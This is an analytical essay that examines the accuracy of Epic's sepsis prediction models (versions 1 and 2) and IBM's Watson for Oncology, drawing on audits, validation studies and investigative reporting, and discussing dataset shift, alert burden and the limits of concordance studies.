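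The model may do better outside Michigan Medicine, a university hospital with many very ill patients. A 2023 study by Patrick Lyons and colleagues covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. It found that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and, as Malcom reports, where sepsis was more common and where more patients had several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. But sepsis is also rarer there, so a smaller share of alerts will be true unless the model's ranking of patients improves enough to compensate.

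More recent tests of version 1 support the same conclusion. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran version 1 silently alongside its successor at four health systems, including Michigan. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so in at least one system it ranked patients as well as Epic had said it would. Yet when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, 86% to 93% of alerts were false.

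*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse results in two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, 7.6% of its alerts were true, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the audit on several grounds, including that the auditors had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients but not for ward doctors and nurses. But the hospital's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, and Epic itself recommended a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model was already missing 67% of cases and would have missed more. Researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence reported that in their own test, higher thresholds led to too many missed cases and made the problem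 of late detection worse. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on it.

The company added that every hospital needs to tune the model to its own patients, and that it supplied a tool for checking the model's accuracy locally. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a STAT News investigation, gives this some support. It says some hospitals reported benefits for patients after refining the model, though this took at least a year. But Dutta and colleagues describe version 1 as having fixed weights. A hospital could change the threshold or send the alerts to different staff, but neither would make the model better at ranking patients. Hospitals could refit the model to their own records only with version 2, which Epic released in 2022. And if a model needs a year of local work before it helps, the vendor's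 AUC is a poor guide to how well it will work when a hospital first switches it on.

Epic also pointed out that the auditors had defined sepsis differently. Singh agreed and said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he objected that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. Epic's description of the model's purpose supports his objection. A spokesperson says in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves and that the model is meant to find the ones they might miss. Billing codes depend on clinicians recognising sepsis, so they are badly suited to testing whether the model finds those patients.

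The same spokesperson said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients in Michigan who might otherwise have been missed. The number is correct, but the hospital would have had alerts in 38 stays for each of those patients, and flagging stays at random would have found nearly as many. An alert also doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. The spokesperson added that the model could identify patients up to four hours earlier than clinicians did. That may be true of some patients, but "up to" gives only the maximum, and Ostermayer and colleagues found that the typical gain was zero.

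Epic also told Pew that the auditors had failed to acknowledge two published studies of the model. The auditors had written only that the model had no *independent* validation. The Colorado study would not have counted as independent, because one of its authors worked for Epic.

Epic also cited evidence on patients' outcomes, including a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Hospitals often change their procedures when they introduce an alert, and a link of this kind does not separate the two effects. Epic's own clinicians wrote that the workflows around such tools "are what give the tools purpose". In September 2021, Epic also publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes (Epic, 2021). This appears to be the Cleveland trial described earlier, which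 tested the flag together with a notice to a pharmacist. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. A hospital might therefore benefit from a programme built around the model, but these results do not support Epic's claims about the model's accuracy.

The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. The auditors complained of an "underbelly" of confidential documents on model performance that no outside expert had reviewed. Epic replied that hospital administrators could see the full formula and that customers could read its accuracy figures. This answers the charge that Epic withheld information from hospitals, but researchers without access to a customer's system still could not check the figures. Singh asked people on Twitter not to "dunk" on Epic, but he argued that the company deserved closer scrutiny because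 it both developed models and controlled the platform on which hospitals ran them.

### Visible false alarms and invisible misses

Clinicians can easily notice false alarms, because each one draws their attention to a patient who turns out not to have sepsis. A missed case produces no alert, so nothing prompts anyone to think about the model. A doctor who diagnoses sepsis herself has little reason to look up the patient's earlier scores. At Michigan, most of the patients the model missed received antibiotics in time, so their treatment would not have raised questions either.

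But false alarms are much weaker evidence of a fault than missed cases. Compared with the useful model in the earlier worked example, a false alarm at Michigan has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 (88% of alerts against 83%), while a missed case has a ratio of about 3.4 (67% of septic patients against 20%). Ward staff were thus least likely to see the strongest evidence against the model. The auditors found it by comparing scores with eventual diagnoses for thousands of patients, including those who had never set off an alert.

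Clinicians had a better chance of spotting the model's reliance on their own decisions. Epic says they could hover over the score to see which factors went into it. A doctor might have noticed that alerts tended to arrive after she had ordered antibiotics, and then found medications among the listed factors. She would then have had specific evidence against using the model as an early warning, and good reason to distrust it before anyone audited it.

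It is hard to establish whether any doctor reasoned this way, because little has been published about what bedside staff thought of the model before June 2021. The clearest complaints come from STAT's investigation, in which employees of several major health systems told reporters that the model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and frequently triggered false alarms. But STAT published this in July 2021, a month after the audit, which may have influenced what people said or remembered.

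Earlier signs of distrust are ambiguous. Michigan Medicine paused the alerts in April 2020, after the start of the pandemic caused a jump in their number, which Piatek describes in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Too many alerts during a pandemic is a different complaint from poor accuracy in normal times. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model was less effective than Michigan's doctors had originally thought, which suggests that some of them had trusted it. Staff elsewhere may well have made complaints to colleagues or managers that were never published.

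The Epic Sepsis Model is weaker evidence of clinicians' judgement than its reputation suggests. Some clinicians distrusted it and were right that it performed badly, but there is little evidence of why they distrusted it or how early they began to. Several of the researchers who documented its faults were doctors, but they did so by analysing records.

Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still running version 1 of the model in August 2025, four years after the audit. Hospitals had more than accuracy to consider. The model came with the record software they already used, and Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2021 that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms.

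## How a model's accuracy changes after clinicians have judged it

A nurse who stopped trusting the Epic Sepsis Model in 2019 may still distrust it today. Since then, her hospital may have taken in different patients, changed its laboratory tests or replaced the model with a newer version. Such changes can affect the model's accuracy, so her distrust may have been unjustified in 2019 and be justified now, or the reverse.

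*AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to a STAT News investigation, shows how much a model's accuracy can change over time. The researchers used a public set of hospital records to train models that resembled commercial sepsis predictors. One of them, a neural network built on the inputs that Epic uses, had an AUC of 0.729 at first and 0.525 a decade later. A clinician who rightly came to trust it in the early years would have ended up relying on predictions little better than chance. The network was a replica of Epic's model, and only some of the models in the study became less accurate.

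### Dataset shift

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) use the term dataset shift for poor performance caused by differences between the data a model receives in a hospital and the data its developers trained it on. They sort the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour.

A model's accuracy can change when a hospital replaces the equipment or software that supplies its data. Laboratories that adopt a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, will detect it in people who would previously have tested negative, so "detectable troponin" no longer means what it did in the training data. A routine update of the record software can also change how a variable is defined, without anyone intending to affect the model.

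Changes in population and setting include new treatments, new diseases, and mergers that bring in new kinds of patients. The widespread use of statins made models that predict heart disease less well calibrated. Moving a model to another hospital can have a similar effect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained separate figures for the nine hospitals in the study of version 1 that Malcom described. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 4% to 8% in the others. A doctor who moved from a hospital where the model was among its most accurate to one where it was among its least accurate would have had good reason to revise her opinion of it, although the software was the same.

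A model's accuracy can change when clinicians, patients or administrators start to act differently. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which was recorded more often after payment rules favoured it over other causes of death. A new set of standard orders can also strongly affect a model's output. Sometimes the model itself causes the change, as when radiologists relied too much on a program for reading mammograms and became worse at detecting disease.

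According to the letter, frontline clinicians should notice when a model's predictions differ from their own judgement, and should often consider whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. The letter also lists things to report, such as new documentation templates, unfamiliar groups of patients, or a model that begins to overestimate risk in one season.

Clinicians can make many of these reports without estimating the model's accuracy. A nurse can report that the laboratory has switched tests without knowing how this affected the AUC, and a technical team can then check. This is more realistic for ward staff than judging accuracy from individual alerts, each of which is very weak evidence. A report that the model's predictions differ from a clinician's own judgement is harder to interpret, because a sound model's predictions will also differ when it detects something the clinician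 has missed.

### The April 2020 pause

Finlayson and colleagues' main example is the University of Michigan's hospital, which switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Karandeep Singh told Piatek that nurses had reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable".

The nurses were right about the number of alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted an alert when a patient scored 6 or more, at most once per patient per day, in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared a week shortly before each system's first Covid-19 case with a week shortly after.

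| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | |

Two weeks later the count had reached 1,504 alerts a day. The pattern was clearest in the larger hospitals, while smaller ones varied.

It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible, because a model trained before 2020 would have learned that fever makes sepsis more likely, and would have raised a patient's score just as much when the fever came from the new virus.

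Singh also co-wrote the 24-hospital study, which appeared four months after the letter and treats dataset shift as only one possible explanation. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients, and their patients were sicker on average. A sound model should flag a larger share of patients when they are sicker.

The missing healthy patients can account for only part of the increase. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from additional patients with high scores. Those patients may have been more seriously ill, or the model may have mistaken Covid-19 for sepsis. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear which explanation is right. But they note that more than a quarter of the people hospitalised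 with Covid-19 in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care, so many of the high scores probably belonged to patients in real danger.

Another set of Michigan records provides a little evidence against a lasting collapse in accuracy. Kamran and colleagues analysed data from October 2018 to December 2020, which includes roughly the first nine months of the pandemic. The AUC before patients met the definition of sepsis was 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 in the 2021 audit, which used records from before the pandemic. Accuracy could still have been very poor for a few weeks without much effect on the two-year average.

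The hospital had good reason to pause the alerts, whichever explanation is right. Staff could not respond to that many. According to the 24-hospital study, even correct alerts might have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. But the nurses' evidence was about their workload. A nurse who concluded from the surge that the model was inaccurate would have been right, but the audit showed that it had already been inaccurate in 2019, when alert numbers were normal.

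### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the audit appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company changed the type of model, the outcome label and the way hospitals adapt the model to their patients.

Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their blood pressure is below a certain value, and gives each resulting group a number. In boosting, the software builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their numbers. Trees let the effect of one measurement depend on another, which the weighted sum in version 1 could do only if its developers had specified the combination in advance. The model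 has 66 inputs and produces a new score every 15 minutes. The score still runs from 0 to 100 but is no longer a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

The new label is Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis by suspected infection and organ failure. Epic told Becker's that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Experts published the definition in 2016, after the period covered by Epic's training records but two years before the company released version 1.

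Using Sepsis-3 resolves Singh's objection to billing codes, but the definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody suspected are still counted as not having it. No test that uses this label can show whether the model would have found them.

Hospitals can also retrain version 2 on their own records. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, used about 250,000.

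### Tests of version 2

In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published the first test of version 2 in several health systems. Andrew Wong and Singh had both worked on the 2021 audit, so they had no obvious reason to favor Epic. The study covered 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. All four systems had tuned version 2 to their own patients and were using it for live alerts, while version 1 ran on the same patients without sending alerts.

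Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, and did better in every system and at every threshold. This time outside researchers largely confirmed the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests.

To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
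|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Septic patients left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but would be far below the threshold at Emory, in Georgia.

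The last row reflects a limitation of the model. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If these patients are counted as missed, the model gave a usable warning for only about 42% of Michigan's septic patients, not 60%.

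Live alerts may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found that recorded sepsis had not become more common after the switch to version 2.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham. Its AUC was 0.89 for the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, on which the hospitals had trained the model, and lowest, at 0.85, for the surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

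The mix of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. They are easy to rank below the seriously ill, which raises the overall AUC. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for the CDC definition. The auditors in 2021 had studied only hospital stays and had relied partly on the CDC's criteria, so it is fairer to compare their 0.63 with 0.69 than with 0.89. That comparison is still rough because the hospitals differ. The best evidence that version 2 is better remains the test in which both versions scored the same patients.

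Accuracy also depended on where patients were when the model scored them. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients are very ill and harder to tell apart. An intensive care nurse and an emergency physician could therefore judge version 2 differently and both be right. Dutta and colleagues checked the AUC weekly for more than five months and found no sign of drift.

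### Accuracy per patient and per prediction

A model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of predictions for one patient. Researchers can judge it by one score per patient or by each prediction separately, and the choice can greatly change its measured accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on the same 31,951 visits to three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The hospitals were running version 2 of the model without showing clinicians its scores, and had not tuned it.

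To calculate the per-patient figure, the researchers used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole visit if the patient never developed sepsis. At a threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for every true one.

To calculate the per-prediction figure, the researchers checked each patient every hour, starting two hours after arrival. At each check, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. By this method, there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

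Tuttle and colleagues give two main reasons for the gap. The per-patient method selects scores by looking back from the onset of sepsis, so it leaves out a false alarm that came two days too early. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave quickly, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they have little time to produce a high score. Another reason is probably that the hourly method compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. By the second day most of the healthy ones have gone home, and the model must rank patients who are all fairly ill.

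The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, because she sees each alert as it arrives, doesn't know whether or when the patient will develop sepsis, and can't discard the alerts that come too early. The per-patient figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know, for example, how many patients on a sepsis watchlist will develop sepsis. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to deal with only four to eight alerts per case of sepsis if an alert counted as correct whenever sepsis developed later in the stay.

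Neither figure exactly reflects how alerts work on the ward, because hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. Early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and each one mutes alerts closer to onset that would have counted as true. This result may understate the model's usefulness, because an alert ten hours before onset counts as false even though a nurse might have welcomed the early notice.

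The Tufts AUC of 0.62 is also low compared with other per-prediction results for version 2. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84, and Wong and colleagues found 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the hospital and the time horizon. Those hospitals had tuned the model, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have helped at Tufts. Averaging over separate hours may also be a harder test. Workload differed less between the studies. At Tufts, one alert in 25 was true, which is within the range of 21 to 35 alerts per case in the other four systems.

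### Which doubts about version 1 apply to version 2

Most alerts from both versions are false. In the four-system study, between 74% and 87% of the patients whom version 2 flagged did not develop sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues could not find a threshold at which more than half of flagged patients developed it. But this is a weaker objection to version 2 than it was to version 1. At MetroHealth, in Cleveland, a version 2 alert raised the probability of sepsis from about 2% to 20%, a likelihood ratio of about 15, compared with 1.9 for version 1 in the 2021 audit. Four in five alerts at MetroHealth were still false because sepsis was so rare there. Whether the alerts are worth the interruption depends on what staff have to do in response.

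Version 2 is much less open to the objection that the model merely repeats what doctors already suspect. When Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign of treatment, version 1 ranked Michigan's patients slightly worse than chance. Wong and colleagues applied a similar test to version 2, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, and the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The model identified the patients it caught a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did, depending on the system.

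Part of the objection still holds, however. The model still uses medication as an input, and Dutta and colleagues found that its AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors who have already ordered that test may learn less from the alert than they would expect from an AUC of 0.89.

Doubts about Epic's published figures need more care because a review that seems to support them covers only version 1 of the sepsis model. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. Readers could easily take the review as the latest word on the model because it came out in March 2026, a month after the four-system test, but its search for studies ended in August 2025.

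The same review also gives a reason not to distrust everything Epic makes. For the company's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an emergency transfer to intensive care, the pooled AUC was 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. For its index of patients nearing the end of life, the pooled AUC was 0.76, well below Epic's figure of 0.89. A clinician who distrusted both of Epic's figures because the company had exaggerated the accuracy of its sepsis model would have been right only about the end-of-life index.

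Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether version 2 improves patients' survival. Clinicians who doubt that it does have no evidence yet that it fails to, but the higher AUC doesn't prove them wrong.

How far these doubts apply depends on which version a hospital runs. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. The Houston emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied switched on version 1 in December 2022, eighteen months after the audit and after Epic had released version 2, so distrust based on the audit was still warranted there.

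Version 1's bad reputation has lasted too. In 2026, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* described it as a "technical flop" whose many alerts led doctors to ignore them or hospitals to turn them off. Clinicians who remember it that way may not notice when their hospital replaces it. The hospitals at all four systems in the 2026 test changed the model that triggered sepsis alerts but not how staff received and handled them. A nurse who had learned to dismiss the old alerts could have dismissed the new ones too, without knowing that they came from a more accurate model.

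## Watson for Oncology and advice that experts could check

An oncologist could find a fault in IBM's Watson for Oncology by reading a single recommendation, whereas researchers found the faults of the Epic Sepsis Model by comparing thousands of scores with patients' eventual diagnoses.

A doctor or nurse entered a cancer patient's details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The software then listed possible treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended), along with journal articles about them. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a STAT investigation from September 2017, puts the price of IBM's Watson products at $200 to $1,000 per patient.

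Watson for Oncology ranked treatments instead of estimating the chance of a condition, so it was an advice system rather than a clinical prediction model in the strict sense. Its accuracy is harder to measure because, while a hospital can check a sepsis alert against the patient's later diagnosis, nobody can observe how a cancer patient would have fared on a treatment she did not receive. Only a trial could show whether patients did better when their doctors used Watson, and by 2017 IBM had not run one.

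Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, told STAT that Watson for Oncology did not need a randomised trial, since nobody had run one for parachutes either. The comparison is weak because a fall without a parachute is almost always fatal, so the benefit of a parachute is obvious. The alternative to Watson was usually an oncologist's own choice, and a difference between two accepted cancer treatments is rarely large enough to see without a trial.

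### Training at Memorial Sloan Kettering

IBM developed the product with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors decided what Watson should recommend. STAT's reporters watched three of them work through treatments for bladder cancer with five IBM engineers. One question was what to offer patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist pointed out that not every decision had a randomised trial to support it, but the group still had to give each option a colour.

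The team planned to feed in cases from the hospital's own patients in later sessions. Watson would still learn which treatments the doctors preferred rather than how long the patients lived. The software searched the medical literature for articles to display beside a recommendation, but it chose the recommendation based on how the doctors had trained it.

Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to randomised trials. His argument is a reasonable one for sharing the hospital's advice, especially on rare cancers that other doctors seldom see. But IBM described the product differently. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of its health division, said the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later claimed she had meant Watson in general. A sales representative said the system could identify new approaches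 to cancer care.

Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that using Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group thought Watson's database showed how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

IBM also told customers that Watson's advice drew on data from real patients. According to internal company documents that STAT published in July 2018, the training relied on a small number of hypothetical patients, called "synthetic" cases. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* adds that engineers wrote the cases, one or two doctors supplied the answers, and nobody consulted a statistician about how many cases were needed.

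Memorial Sloan Kettering said that it had started with real patients and that IBM later decided synthetic cases would work better, because old records do not reflect the newest standards of care. That concern was fair. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week of one conference presentation. But hypothetical patients have no outcomes, so the software could learn from them only what the doctors already believed.

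A small set of training cases also leaves gaps. The Hospitalist reported that Watson had more than 1,000. If these covered all seven cancers that Watson handled in 2017, there were about 150 for each. The breast cancer module alone had 270 patient attributes, so many combinations of illness and complication would not have appeared in training.

### The internal slides

The documents were slides that Norden had presented in June and July 2017, while he was deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, they described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified. Some of the advice conflicted with national treatment guidelines. The slides also said that IBM had designed studies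 to produce favourable results.

In the most alarming example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning about severe or fatal haemorrhage, and doctors should not give it to someone who is already bleeding badly.

This was probably a test case. A Memorial Sloan Kettering spokesperson told STAT that the hospital believed the recommendation came from system testing and did not concern a real patient. That wording leaves some doubt, and the hospital had reason to want this to be true, but no published account identifies a patient who received the treatment.

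Watson gave similar advice for a real patient at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme et al., 2021) reports that Watson recommended a combination that included bevacizumab for a person with advanced lung cancer. A panel of oncologists judged it unacceptable, partly because of the bleeding risk. The patient's doctors had already chosen a treatment without seeing Watson's advice, so the error did no harm.

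STAT reported no deaths from the use of Watson, according to Healthcare Dive. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, goes further and writes that no patients were harmed, but the evidence does not establish that. Many people with advanced cancer die regardless of treatment, so a hospital could easily miss that a poor recommendation had shortened someone's life.

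The slides included complaints from customers. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM's executives that the product was "a piece of shit", according to Gizmodo. The doctor said the hospital had bought it for marketing and in the hope that it would improve, but could not use it for most cases. This complaint was more about usefulness than safety. Sujal Shah, an oncologist at the same hospital, complained more mildly to STAT that he had not learned anything new about a patient from Watson.

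IBM replied that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". It said it had released 11 updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines, and that 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products. The updates may well have corrected some errors, but they do not explain why IBM had told customers that the advice came from real patients' data, a claim it still maintained after STAT published the slides.

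### Who knew, and when

In December 2016 IBM publicised a study from Manipal Hospitals in India in which Watson's advice matched that of the hospital's cancer specialists in 90% of breast cancer cases. Norden said the figure showed that the system was useful, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*. By the following summer he was presenting slides that called Watson's advice "often inaccurate".

Watson Health's managers reportedly received those slides. Within days of one of the presentations, IBM arranged for Gizmodo to interview Shah, who said Jupiter's doctors sometimes used Watson for an extra opinion when they disagreed. Norden left IBM in early August 2017 to join another health data company.

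By the time STAT published its first investigation in September, doctors in Denmark, the Netherlands and South Korea were openly criticising Watson's advice. The public did not learn for another ten months that IBM's own medical specialists had found unsafe recommendations. The slides stayed inside the company for about a year.

Hospitals kept adopting the product in the meantime. IBM said in July 2018 that its oncology and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017. If IBM had shared the warnings, the customers caring for roughly 40,000 of those patients could have had them before using the software.

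### How often Watson's advice matched doctors' choices

IBM's main evidence for the product was "concordance", the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the treatment doctors chose. Most concordance studies counted a match if the doctors' choice was among the green or amber options.

The study IBM promoted most was published in full as *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda, Norden and colleagues, 2018). Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors on the best way* gives results for three other cancers at the same hospital group, and *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* summarises a larger study in Thailand.

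Three Chinese hospitals ran their own comparisons. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) covers patients in Wenzhou, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covers patients in Shanghai. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers advanced lung cancer in Beijing.

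*Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) examined advanced stomach cancer in South Korea. The approximate Korean rate below comes from *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020). The Danish result comes from an unpublished trial with 31 virtual patients at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

| Country | Cancer | Cases | Agreement |
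|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 93% |
| India | Lung | 112 | 96% |
| India | Colon | 126 | 81% |
| India | Rectal | 124 | 93% |
| Thailand | Nine types | 590 | 80–81% |
| China (Shanghai) | Colorectal | 250 | 91% |
| China (Wenzhou) | Colorectal | 175 | 67% |
| China (Beijing) | Advanced lung | 165 | 73% |
| South Korea | Advanced stomach | 65 | about 40% |
| Denmark | Various | 31 | about 33% |

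The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 studies of Watson, with agreement rates from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for older patients, for advanced disease and in places where the recommended drugs were hard to obtain. Some disagreements had non-medical causes. In one South Korean study, national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

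The Danish doctors decided not to buy Watson. Their sample was so small that the true rate could have been anywhere from about 19% to 50%. But Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the oncology department, also objected that Watson's advice relied too heavily on American studies and too little on large international ones. His objection was plausible, since doctors at one American hospital had trained the software.

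### Where the 93% came from

The highest figures need as much scrutiny as the lowest. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, found three different rates of agreement in the Indian breast cancer study.

The hospital's specialists had chosen treatments for the 638 cases between 2014 and 2016, and the researchers ran the same cases through Watson in 2016. The specialists' choice was among Watson's green options in 46% of cases, and among its green or amber options in 73%. The researchers then asked the specialists to reconsider the cases that still did not match, in case new drugs or guidelines had changed their minds. The new matches raised the figure to 93%.

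The specialists did not know what Watson had recommended when they reconsidered cases, which is a strength of the study. But they reconsidered only the roughly 170 mismatches, and about 130 of those became matches. Because nobody reopened the other cases, the second round could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it.

Treating a match with Watson's 2016 advice as still up to date would be right in many cases, but it assumes that Watson's advice was itself up to date, which was part of what the study needed to find out. Coiera argues that only the 73% from the first comparison is usable.

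Even the 73% figure depends on how many options Watson listed. If a cancer had ten standard treatments and Watson marked five of them green or amber, a doctor who picked one of the ten at random would match it half the time. Coiera could not tell from the paper how long the amber lists were, so it is unclear how much of the 73% reflects good advice. If the South Korean rate of about 40% counts fewer of the listed options than the Indian rate does, that may partly explain why it is lower.

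Two trained doctors read each record and entered the relevant details into Watson by hand. The researchers did not test whether both doctors would have entered the same case in the same way. They also left out several rarer types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on.

### What agreement can prove

A better measurement of agreement would still not show whether the advice was right. Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. A machine that always chose the best treatment would agree with them 80% of the time, while a machine that copied all their choices, including the 20 mistakes, would agree 100% of the time.

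A poor machine could also agree with the doctors in 80% of cases. It might repeat all 20 of their mistakes, match 60 of their good choices, and give bad advice in the remaining 20 cases, so it would be right for only 60 patients. A machine with an 80% agreement rate could therefore be better than the doctors or much worse.

Di Nucci and colleagues distinguish between two reasons a hospital might hand a task to a machine. The machine might do it better, or it might do it about as well and save time. High agreement in a concordance study is relevant to the second reason. At Manipal, for example, 20 doctors typically spent a week studying cases before discussing them, and for every case they discussed, they had no time for five others. If Watson could give nearly the same answers in seconds, it might help with those five. High agreement cannot support the first reason, because a machine that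 is better than doctors has to disagree with them sometimes.

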